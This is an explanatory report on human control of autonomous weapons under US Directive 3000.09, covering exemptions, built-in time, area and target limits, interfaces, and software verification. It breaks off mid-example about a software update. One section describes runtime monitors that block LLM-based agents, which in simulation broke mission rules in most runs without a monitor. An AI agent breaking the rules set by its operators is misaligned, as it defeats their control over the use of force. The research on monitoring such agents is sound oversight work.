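# Human control of autonomous weapons by design: software verification, testing, and the exception for urgent military need

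## What control by design means and which weapons the rules cover

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Nobody decides on the individual attack, so people have to exercise most of their control beforehand, through the way engineers build the weapon, the checks and tests it must pass, and the written instructions for its use. Control by design means human control through limits, checks and procedures that people set before activation. The most detailed public rule on the subject is a US Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023.

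A loitering munition shows where the decisions fall. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, finds a target and dives into it. The Israeli Harpy could already do this against radar transmitters in the early 1990s, and it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Suppose a unit sends a weapon of this kind to search a valley for air-defense radars. By the time it leaves the launcher, people have made at least these decisions:

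- Engineers chose the sensor, the signals that count as an enemy radar, how close a match the software needs before it attacks, and what the weapon does if it finds nothing.
- Testers chose the conditions in which to try it and the rate of error they would tolerate.
- Lawyers and officials decided that the armed forces could lawfully acquire it and that units could have it.
- A commander decided to use it here, picked the valley and the hours, and judged that the intelligence about friendly and civilian transmitters nearby was good enough.
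- An operator entered the search area and launched.

Few decisions remain after that. An operator may be able to watch the weapon and call off an attack, but only if it has a working radio link. Without a link, if the enemy moves a radar next to a hospital an hour after launch, only a limit built in earlier can prevent the strike.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The definitions come from the glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of the directive. The valley weapon, flying without a link, is clearly an autonomous weapon system.

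An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon system whose operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It still picks and attacks targets by itself. One example is a warship's defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to halt it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American firm AeroVironment, fit this description. According to Just Security, a human pilot flew them for most of the mission, and the guidance system could keep pursuing the chosen target if the data link dropped. A semi-autonomous weapon may perform tasks such as finding and tracking possible targets, ranking the selected ones and timing the shot on its own, as long as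 the operator decides what to attack.

The same machine can be both an autonomous weapon, which *can* select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous one, which is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. Anduril, another American firm, has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission with an operator supervising, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Settings and standing instructions make such a drone semi-autonomous, though its hardware would allow it to operate autonomously. Disputes over real cases tend to involve this difference between what a weapon can do and how it is meant to be used. A 2021 United Nations report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts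 concluded that it had worked autonomously, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes that.

The phrase "specific target group" is also unclear in some cases. The glossary gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example and rules out a general class, such as every tank of one model. But it does not settle a case that Just Security raises, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks across the area, it is hard to say whether an operator selected them.

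Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop", who approves each engagement, or "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. These terms roughly match the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised classes.

### The checks made before use

Verification checks that a system was built to its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need in its intended setting. If the specification for the valley weapon lists a signal pattern that a civilian airport's radar also produces, the weapon can pass every verification check and still attack the airport. Validation should catch that mistake because it also tests whether the specification is right.

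Test and evaluation means running the system under set conditions and judging the results. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the weapon, and operational testing takes place under realistic conditions of use. Tactics, techniques and procedures are the written instructions on how units are to use a weapon. For the valley weapon, they might forbid any launch within a certain distance of an airport. If the unit obeyed, this rule would make up for a limit that the engineers had left out.

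The Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target after launch as semi-autonomous. Its reason is that procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. The missile itself cannot tell a chosen target from another of the same kind.

All this work is meant to prevent unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage.

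### Directive 3000.09 and its standard of human judgment

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first edition of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) on November 21, 2012. In FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who later led the rewrite, called it "in many ways the world's first policy statement" on autonomous weapons. A 2017 amendment only updated titles and references. The full reissue took effect on January 25, 2023. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department revised the directive because of advances in technology, its own reorganization and a changed security environment, and described the core as unchanged. The document grew from 15 pages to 24, Breaking Defense reported, with the addition of a flowchart for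 deciding which weapons need extra approval, a working group to advise on them, and the department's ethical principles for AI. Horowitz told reporters that the reissue was "not a major policy change", Inside Defense reported.

Paragraph 1.2.a contains the central rule, which is that the department will design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version of this sentence differs by only one verb, and neither edition defines the quoted phrase. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations said the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. A supervised gun with seconds to stop a missile and a munition that searches for an hour need different arrangements for human judgment.

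In place of a definition, the rest of the paragraph lists means:

1. Weapons go through verification, validation and realistic testing, and the department establishes training, doctrine and procedures for them. Together these measures must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, that it finishes engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended (or else stops or asks the operator), and that it is robust enough to keep failures and their consequences down.
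2. Hardware and software include suitable safety features, protection against tampering and intrusion, controls for the operator, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain.
3. The operator's interface makes clear which actions the person performs and which the system performs, shows the system's status, and comes with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

So human judgment, as the directive uses the term, depends as much on the weapon and the organization around it as on anyone's state of mind during an attack. A commander who knows from tests how the valley weapon behaves, and who chooses the valley, may meet the standard without ever seeing the radar. The 2012 text stated that these measures "will ensure" the desired behavior. The 2023 text replaced this with "sufficient confidence," a weaker but more believable assurance. Paragraph 1.2.b also requires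 anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

Neither edition contains a general requirement for a human in the loop, though officials sometimes speak as if one did. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That statement contradicts the directive, which defines a weapon able to attack without further human intervention and sets out who may approve one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes a similar mistake before the 2023 reissue, when an Army colonel developing counter-drone technology believed that the policy forbade autonomy in uses that it allowed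 and even exempted from extra approval.

The directive does not ban any class of autonomous weapon either. Weapons outside a short list of exemptions require a senior review, in which three senior defense officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

### What falls outside the directive and what escapes senior review

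Some systems are exempt from all of the directive's rules on judgment, testing and approval. The 2023 list of exemptions covers cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (by laser or wire, for example), mines, unexploded ordnance, and systems that are not weapon systems. The exemption for mines is odd because a mine, like an autonomous weapon, attacks with no further human decision. An unarmed drone that finds targets for other units' weapons is also exempt, however autonomous it is.

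The rules also cover other weapons but exempt them from the senior review. These exemptions changed more between editions than descriptions of the changes as minor clarifications suggest.

| Weapon and use | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt. On an uncrewed platform, the design must keep the weapon from choosing new targets after it loses communications | Exempt if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. No clause on lost communications |
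| Operator-supervised local defense of staffed installations and crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks | Exempt, except where the weapon selects humans as targets | Exempt for materiel targets only. Networked defense also qualifies, even with the weapon away from the installation |
| Operator-supervised defense of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations | Not exempt | Exempt for materiel targets |
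| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jamming | Exempt | Exempt |

Materiel means equipment, and a saturation attack is one with so many incoming weapons at once that it overwhelms the defenders. The main expansion is in the third row. In 2012, letting a supervised weapon fire at machine speed without senior approval was justified because people's lives depended on it. Since 2023, such weapons have also been allowed to do this to protect drones and uncrewed boats. Neither wording makes clear how the rule applies when the incoming target is a crewed aircraft, which is equipment with a person inside.

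An exemption removes only the senior review. The rules on design, verification and testing still apply whatever route the weapon takes through procurement, and so does the legal review of whether the armed forces may lawfully acquire and use it. The 2023 edition also requires the under secretary for acquisition to make sure that programs document why a weapon is exempt. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. For a drone like the Altius, a change of settings could be enough to do that.

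### The update ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, until September 3 to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and called for a review every year after that. The department appears not to have published a new edition by early December, though it could have signed one without releasing it. The 2023 edition remains the latest public text, and no change to its definitions, standard or exemptions is public.

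The memorandum only loosely indicates what an update would contain, and it does not mention the human-judgment standard. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, backed by rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Outside experts interviewed in Freedberg's (2026) *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* traced much of the memorandum to the government's quarrel with the AI company Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Horowitz, by then out of government, told NOTUS that possible changes to the directive did not worry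 him much because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He would rather see Congress legislate on human decisions about force.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill that would write the human-judgment standard and the existing review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon, that a fail-safe allows manual control, and that the system records how it selected its targets. NOTUS found that the bill gave little detail about what human judgment would look like, and a list of features does leave that question open. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the bill, but its announcement does not describe the provisions on autonomy. A statute would matter because a department can rewrite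 or waive its own directive but would need Congress's permission to do the same to a law.

The organization that will use these weapons is also changing. A Pentagon memo of November 30 sets a deadline of October 1, 2027 for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its first working capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The directive applies to every combatant command, so it would also bind this one.

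### Whether targeting software counts as a weapon

The order to update the directive set off an argument about its main definition. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, want it to cover software. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, they start from the existing definition, which covers systems that select and engage targets without further intervention but doesn't specify what those systems are made of. Software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and determines when they strike could meet that definition even if each drone only carries out an order. They propose a definition that covers any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is in a munition or in the software that commands one.

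Bondar and Mande's main evidence is Ukraine, where drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides and a program called Delta coordinates Ukraine's fleet of about 400 types of drone. Delta shows that such software can become central to a war, but it is not an example of software that attacks on its own authority, a step they expect "eventually". They are also inconsistent about the hardware, writing first that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

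The gap they point to is real, though. The glossary defines an operator as a person. Suppose a program picks a target with nobody involved and sends a drone to it. Taken alone, the drone is not autonomous, because it did not select the target, and it is not semi-autonomous either, because no operator did. Its classification then depends on whether the program and the drone together make up one weapon system, and the directive refers readers to a separate military dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system". The 2023 edition made this more awkward by adding the exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems, which was not in the 2012 list. An office could cite that exclusion to keep its targeting software out of the senior review.

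Just Security takes a milder view, though the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. It argues that the definitions need worked examples and clearer boundaries but do not need to be redrawn. It concedes that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected systems more than in any single weapon, and that it is unclear where AI agents that plan operations and propose them to commanders fit.

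Software that only advises is the harder and more pressing case. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to NOTUS. If a person approved every target, that use falls outside both the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and the one Bondar and Mande propose. Yet they also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. A thousand attacks in a day is about one every minute and a half. At that pace, a formal approval may involve very little checking, and no definition of a weapon will settle how much checking is enough.

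## Building limits on time, place and target into the weapon

A pilot can understand an order to stay inside a valley and spare the hospital, but a weapon flying without a radio link can only compare sensor readings with stored values. Someone therefore has to translate each restriction into a signal pattern, coordinates, a clock setting or a count before launch. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on weapons with built-in constraints against offensive use, treats this translation as the main difficulty with such weapons.

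*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts controls into those on the weapon, those on its environment and those that work through its users. This scheme has shaped the international talks. It came from a joint project of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

### Five limits on the weapon

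Engineers choose the types of target a weapon can attack, and a commander may narrow the choice for a mission. They express this choice as a target profile, a set of measurable features that triggers an attack when sensor readings match it. Boulanin and colleagues list heat, weight, density, velocity, electromagnetic signature and image recognition as possible features. The valley weapon's radio receiver picks up pulses, and its software compares their frequency and rhythm with a stored library of enemy radars.

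Lookalikes can defeat this check. A loose profile matches civilian transmitters, while a tight one misses an enemy radar whose crew has changed its settings. The crew can also put a cheap decoy transmitter beside a house. More fundamentally, a profile describes an object, not its legal status. Warships and incoming missiles are military by nature, so a close match is good evidence of a lawful target. A bridge is a lawful target only while its use makes it one, and a sensor that recognizes bridges cannot detect how they are being used. People are even harder to assess, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that weapons aimed at people will probably need live supervision or direct remote control in all circumstances.

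A commander decides where the weapon should search, and an operator enters the boundary of that area as coordinates. Software compares these with the position that the weapon calculates from satellite signals and its own motion sensors. Designers must decide whether the boundary applies to the weapon or to its target, since a weapon inside the boundary can hit something outside it. They can also have the software check a no-strike list of places, such as schools and hospitals, before an attack.

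If an enemy jams the satellite signals, the weapon falls back on its motion sensors, whose error grows during the flight. A careful design shrinks the permitted area by the possible error, so an error of up to 300 meters puts the outermost 300 meters off limits. Spoofing is worse because a false signal can make the software place the weapon inside the boundary when it is outside, so the location check passes. Even with perfect navigation, the check can pass wrongly if the map is wrong, for instance when the no-strike list omits a clinic that opened last week. A boundary also does not specify which objects inside it the commander meant to attack. In Just Security's example of a scattered tank formation, the swarm could stay within its assigned area and still attack tanks that nobody had selected.

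The commander also decides how long the weapon may search, and an onboard clock enforces the limit. This limit is the hardest to defeat from outside because the clock needs no external signal, but engineers must specify whether it starts at launch, at activation or on arrival. Its weak point is the assumption that the area will stay much the same until time runs out. Under a two-hour limit, for example, a column of refugees could arrive while the weapon is still searching. Boulanin and colleagues link time with mobility because a weapon that travels farther and stays longer encounters more unforeseen circumstances.

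Hardware partly limits the number of engagements, because a munition with one warhead can attack only once. On a drone with several missiles, or in a swarm, software has to count them, and a commander can set the cap below the number of munitions aboard. A commander who wants one radar destroyed might send ten drones to be sure. If jamming cuts the links between them, each drone counts only its own attack, and the swarm may make ten. Separate targeting software, of the kind CSIS wants the directive to cover, creates a similar problem, because a cap on each drone doesn't limit how many drones the software sends.

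Finally, engineers build in conditions for aborting, and users adjust them before launch. When the weapon crosses a boundary or malfunctions, it may stop, destroy itself or return to a chosen place. Each response has risks. Debris from a self-destruct can fall on a village, and a weapon that cannot determine its position may not make it back. Aborting when people enter the area is especially difficult because the weapon has to detect them. The valley weapon's receiver can detect radar pulses but not a school bus, so a rule to abort for civilians would not work without a camera or other sensor and software to interpret its data.

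An enemy can also exploit a cautious abort rule. If jamming always makes the weapon return, the enemy can protect the radar with only a jammer. The directive allows for this trade-off. The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by "never engaging targets".

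### The abort rule in the 2012 and 2023 editions

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagements or "seek additional human operator input before continuing". The 2023 edition keeps this rule and adds geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to the timeframe. Under the 2012 sentence alone, a munition could have followed a radar truck out of its assigned valley and still complied, provided that it struck in time.

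The 2023 edition also requires a weapon to *obtain* operator input before it continues, where the 2012 edition required it only to *seek* input. Read literally, the older wording would let a weapon send a request, get no answer and carry on. Under the newer wording, a weapon without a link to its operator must terminate the engagement because it cannot obtain input.

To follow the rule, the software has to predict when and where an attack will end. If the valley weapon has a limit of forty minutes and detects a radar in the thirty-eighth, an approach and dive lasting three minutes would end after the limit. The software must estimate this before it commits the weapon to the attack. If the attack would end too late, it must either abandon the target or get an operator's consent. It needs the same kind of estimate for a moving target near the edge of the area.

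The 2023 glossary does not define "engagement" by itself, but it defines an unintended engagement as a use of force, which suggests that the term covers an attack and not the search before it. On that reading, the rule does not cover what a weapon should do if its search time ends before it finds a target. It also does not specify how to terminate an engagement, so a program could choose self-destruction, a return flight or a harmless crash. The limits come from what commanders and operators intend, but someone must enter them as settings. If a commander intends to avoid a road and nobody enters it, the software has no instruction to avoid it.

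For weapons that go to senior review, officials check before formal development that the design can follow the abort rule. The 2023 edition added a check, absent from the 2012 list, that the design and the planned manner of use together account for risks to "non-targets". This matters because a weapon can stay within every limit its commander set and still kill someone standing beside the radar. Verification determines whether the finished software respects the limits.

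### When the radio link fails

The 2012 edition also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they could engage only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. The Ukrainian drones in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, would arguably have met this requirement. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course, prioritize targets and detonate by themselves after losing the signal.

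The 2023 text has no such sentence, but other provisions preserve much of its effect. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode, so it loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and must go to senior review unless another exemption applies. Designers must also minimize the consequences of failures, and the glossary lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes. Horowitz, who led the rewrite, told reporters that one aim was to clarify the language, according to Breaking Defense, so the department may have removed the sentence because it was redundant.

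The old sentence differed slightly from the 2023 exemption. The exemption depends on how the department *intends* the weapon to function, while the old sentence concerned what the design would let it do. For example, a drone might be able to run a whole mission alone but have settings that require an operator's consent for each target. If the link fails and a software fault then skips the request for consent, nobody intended the result. The 2012 rule required designers to prevent this, and testers could check by cutting the link and seeing whether the drone picked a new target. The 2023 edition covers the case only through its general duty to minimize failures, and each program has to work out what that duty requires.

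The old sentence only set a condition for skipping the senior review, so a weapon that could not meet it could still go to the three senior officials for approval.

The omission matters most where jamming is routine. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition. Just Security reports that it can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Armed forces facing heavy jamming have a strong reason to let their own drones do the same. Restoring the 2012 sentence would barely restrict weapons that really are semi-autonomous, since it prohibits only what they are not supposed to do.

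### How much a smaller search area helps

The following example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. A search area holds 20 civilian objects that resemble the target, and the weapon has a 1% chance of attacking each one, independently of the others. Write *p* for that chance and *n* for the number of objects. The chance that the weapon spares one object is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it spares all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is therefore:

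P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a weapon has an independent 1% chance of error for each of 20 objects in an area, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If the commander cuts the area to a quarter and the objects are evenly spread, 5 remain, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. To get the same result in the full area, engineers would have to reduce the error rate for each object from 1% to about 0.25%. Shrinking the area is much easier than improving the recognition system that much, but the real target may then lie outside the area.

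The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because they often share a cause, such as haze that blurs every image or a gap in the data used to build the recognition software. In the table, the average chance of error stays at 1% for each object, and only the way the errors arise changes.

| How the errors arise | Chance of at least one wrongful attack, 20 objects | Same, 5 objects |
|---|---|---|
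| Independently for each object | 18% | 5% |
| Only in bad conditions, which affect one mission in ten and give a 10% chance per object | 9% | 4% |
| From a single flaw that appears on 1% of missions and makes the weapon attack every lookalike | 1% | 1% |

In every row, the smaller area cuts the expected number of wrongful attacks from 0.2 per mission to 0.05, but it does not always reduce the chance of having any. With a single shared flaw, bad missions are just as likely in the smaller area, though each involves 5 wrongful attacks instead of 20. A cap of one engagement would reduce that number to one. A cap is therefore most valuable against shared flaws, which the simple formula leaves out.

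The formula also leaves out where civilian objects are and how often the weapon looks at each one. Civilian objects cluster in towns and along roads, so a quarter of the area may contain most of them. A weapon that circles for an hour looks at each object many times. If every look carried an independent 1% risk, 5 objects seen four times each would be as dangerous as 20 seen once, which is one reason to set a time limit as well as a boundary. Repeated looks at the same object are rarely independent, however, because whatever caused an error on one pass is likely to cause it again.

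### Controls on the surroundings and the users

A commander can also limit how many civilian objects are in the area, which the SIPRI and ICRC scheme calls a control on the environment. Forces can declare and enforce an exclusion zone at sea or in the air, and put up barriers and warning signs on land. Armed forces already take such measures when they use sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and autonomous air defenses. They may have no practical way to do so in a populated area.

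User controls let people supervise the weapon, shut it down or veto an attack. At a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, Boulanin and colleagues worked through fictional land, sea and air scenarios with experts, and found no single combination of controls that suits every case. They use one kind of control to make up for the weakness of another. If an enemy can jam the link, supervision may fail, so the weapon needs a narrower target type and a fail-safe. If missiles are arriving too fast for anyone to judge each one, the weapon and its surroundings need stricter limits.

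They doubt that limits on the weapon will be enough by themselves in most combat, because the law of war requires judgments about a particular situation that can't be reduced to stored values. They base this on law and earlier research on automation, not on weapons trials. The scheme helps planners see what to weigh but gives no figures for how small the area or how short the search should be.

It has nonetheless been influential. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes its three kinds of control as widely accepted. She notes that the chair's summary of the 2020 UN talks on autonomous weapons used the same three as a basis for further work and named target profiles, time-frame and scope of movement among the constraints.

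### Interfaces and the off switch

Operators enter the limits through an interface, which consists of the screens, buttons and software that connect them to the weapon. If they mistype a coordinate, the weapon will operate within the wrong boundary. A good interface would show the boundary on a map before launch. After launch, it would show the time remaining and how certain the weapon's position is, for as long as the communication link lasts.

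The directive's requirements for interfaces are general. The 2012 version required "traceable" feedback on the system's status, while the 2023 version requires "transparent" feedback. The new word emphasizes what an operator can understand during the mission over what an investigator can reconstruct later, although a separate clause of the 2023 text still requires technology that the relevant staff can audit.

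Boulanin and colleagues collected more specific advice from research on robots. Designers should fit the display to the place where the operator works, free the operator from steering, and show how accurate each piece of information is likely to be, perhaps with colors. Puscas adds that an interface gives real control only if people can achieve their goals with it and have had adequate training, and both become harder as the weapon grows more complex. Some operators will trust the machine too much even with a good display.

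What an operator can do through the interface also varies. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, adapted from work by Daniele Amoroso and others:

1. The operator deliberates about a target before every use of force.
2. The system offers a list of targets and the operator chooses.
3. The system chooses and the operator must approve.
4. The system chooses and attacks unless the operator cancels.

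Only the last is openly an autonomous weapon. But Boulanin and colleagues warn that if operators approve a list or a proposal without scrutinizing it, the weapon is in effect autonomous and only looks remote-controlled.

An operator can stop a weapon remotely only if the link works and the command arrives in time. The delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. If the final dive lasts ten seconds and a stop command takes thirty to arrive, a command sent during the dive will be too late. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior. When a weapon is beyond radio contact, only its own timer and abort function can do this.

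Supervision also takes people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which running robots safely takes one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. By that formula, ten drones with one warhead each would need 21 people. Just Security reports that Anduril, by contrast, describes its system as putting teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator". Better software may have lowered the number needed, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about how much one supervisor can watch.

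### Tampering and intrusion

Because anyone who can rewrite a limit can remove it, the directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outside interference. The 2023 edition broadened the 2012 wording, "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", to cover unauthorized parties interfering with the system's operation. For example, an enemy who feeds the valley weapon a false position can steer its attack toward the wrong place without taking control of it.

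Anti-tamper measures protect the hardware, for example by encrypting its memory or erasing it when someone opens the case. Some weapons will crash without exploding, and an enemy who recovers one and reads its target library learns which signals to avoid and which to imitate with a decoy. Cybersecurity protects the software and the commands. If a weapon accepts commands from anyone, an enemy could use the off switch to stop it or send new coordinates that direct it at its owner. Authentication, which checks that a command came from an authorized sender, reduces both risks, but it can also block a genuine command if the operator's equipment fails.

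A weapon's owner may be the one who wants to remove its limits. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers weapons that a state builds with constraints such as geofencing (a software boundary on where the weapon can operate) to reassure its rivals. That reassurance requires safeguards against the owner removing the constraints, and some way to check that the owner is not building replacements without them. The directive has a more modest aim, since the department is trying to control its own units rather than convince a rival, but it raises the same technical question of who can change the settings. If a unit in the field can lift a boundary without leaving a record, the boundary restrains the unit no more than a written order would.

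### Runtime monitors and hardware stops

Engineers have recently worked on enforcing limits with a separate checker that reviews each action just before the system carries it out. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" of this kind for weapons in 2009. The approach is attractive because the checker can be small and simple even when the AI that proposes the actions is too complex to analyze. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes this approach for AI agents, which act by sending commands to other software. Testers write precise rules, such as which kinds of action need prior authorization, and the checker blocks any command that breaks one.

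The most concrete results come from simulation. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for agents based on language models. It checks three kinds of rule together: where an effect lands, the order and time window of actions, and whether the free text in a record agrees with its structured fields. Earlier monitors checked these separately, but an action can land in an acceptable place and still come too late. Agents broke the rules in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. After four out of five refusals, the agent still reached a permitted outcome. Each refusal also identified the rule behind it, which would help an investigator.

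Those are strong results for enforcing rules as written, but they do not address the failures that worry weapon designers most, such as a spoofed position that leads the monitor to approve an attack in the wrong place. Some rules are also hard to enforce exactly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* describes "behavioral contracts", which guarantee only that an agent will comply with at least a stated probability, since its behavior varies from run to run. With a 99% contract, the earlier search-area calculation would apply again.

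Blocking an action is also harder in flight than in an office program, because a drone that may not attack still has to fly somewhere. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which covers autonomous systems in general, describes enforcement as steering the system to keep it within a permitted range of states. A weapon would need similar enforcement, with a safe course ready for every attack that the monitor blocks.

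*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes moving the last check into dedicated hardware inside the weapon, so that a refusal or a withdrawn permission physically stops the weapon even where communications are down. Hardware is harder to alter than software, and it can enforce whatever the operator loaded before launch. But a commander who withdraws permission an hour after launch still needs a communications link to the weapon. Engineers could avoid this by making the permission expire unless someone keeps renewing it, but then an enemy could disarm the weapon by jamming the renewals.

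## Verifying and validating the software

Suppose the valley weapon's specification contains this requirement: "The weapon shall not begin an attack unless its calculated position is inside the search boundary." Engineers feed the software thousands of positions on both sides of the line, and it passes verification because it permits an attack only from those inside. Then, in an exercise, the weapon is 100 meters inside the boundary when it detects and attacks a radar 400 meters ahead, across a road that the commander drew the boundary to protect. The software met the requirement, but it fails validation because the commander wanted no attacks across the road.

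To fix this, engineers have to rewrite the requirement so that the predicted point of impact must also lie inside the boundary. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that requirements for autonomous behavior are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. It adds that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

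### Operating states and the transition matrix

Directive 3000.09 uses two ideas from software engineering, the operating state and the state transition matrix, to decide when changed software needs new testing. The Department of Defense's 2023 glossary defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A state transition matrix describes which states the system can move between.

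A simplified valley weapon has five states. It cannot attack in *safe*, looks for radars in *search*, follows one in *track*, dives in *engage*, and breaks off in *abort*. In the matrix below, a 1 means the software can move directly from the state on the left to the state at the top.

| From / to | safe | search | track | engage | abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| search | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
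| track | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| engage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| abort | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The software has eight transitions between states. It moves from safe to search only after an operator activates the weapon. It moves from track to engage only if the weapon is still activated and both the weapon's position and the predicted point of impact are inside the boundary. The software moves to abort if the weapon crosses the boundary, time runs out, a malfunction occurs or an operator gives a stop command, and then returns to safe.

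The engineers want to show that the weapon cannot reach the engage state without activation and a position inside the boundary. The engage column contains a single 1, in the track row, so the weapon can enter engage only from track, and only when the conditions on that transition are met. The safe row also contains a single 1, so the weapon can leave safe only through activation.

Matrix multiplication gives the same answer and works for systems too large to check by eye. If *M* is the matrix, the entry of *M*^*k* in the safe row and engage column is the number of routes from safe to engage that take exactly *k* steps. This entry is 0 when *k* is 1 or 2, and 1 when *k* is 3 (safe, search, track, engage). To confirm that a condition is unavoidable, the engineers change the 1 for the transition that depends on it to 0 and check whether any route from safe to engage remains. In this example,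 removing either of the two conditional transitions leaves no route.

### An update that opens a forbidden path

After some test flights, the engineers notice that brief losses of the satellite signal are aborting good attacks. They write an update that makes the weapon resume its attack if the signal is available within five seconds of an abort. This update puts a 1 in the abort row of the matrix, under engage.

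The engineers intended the new rule for attacks that had already passed every check, but it also applies when the software aborts for other reasons. If the weapon crosses the boundary while tracking a radar, it aborts. The new rule then sends it into an attack from outside the boundary, because the satellite signal is fine and five seconds have not passed. If an operator with a working link cancels an attack, the weapon resumes it for the same reason. The three-step entry of the matrix rises from 1 to 2, because the weapon can now go from safe to search to abort to engage without tracking anything.

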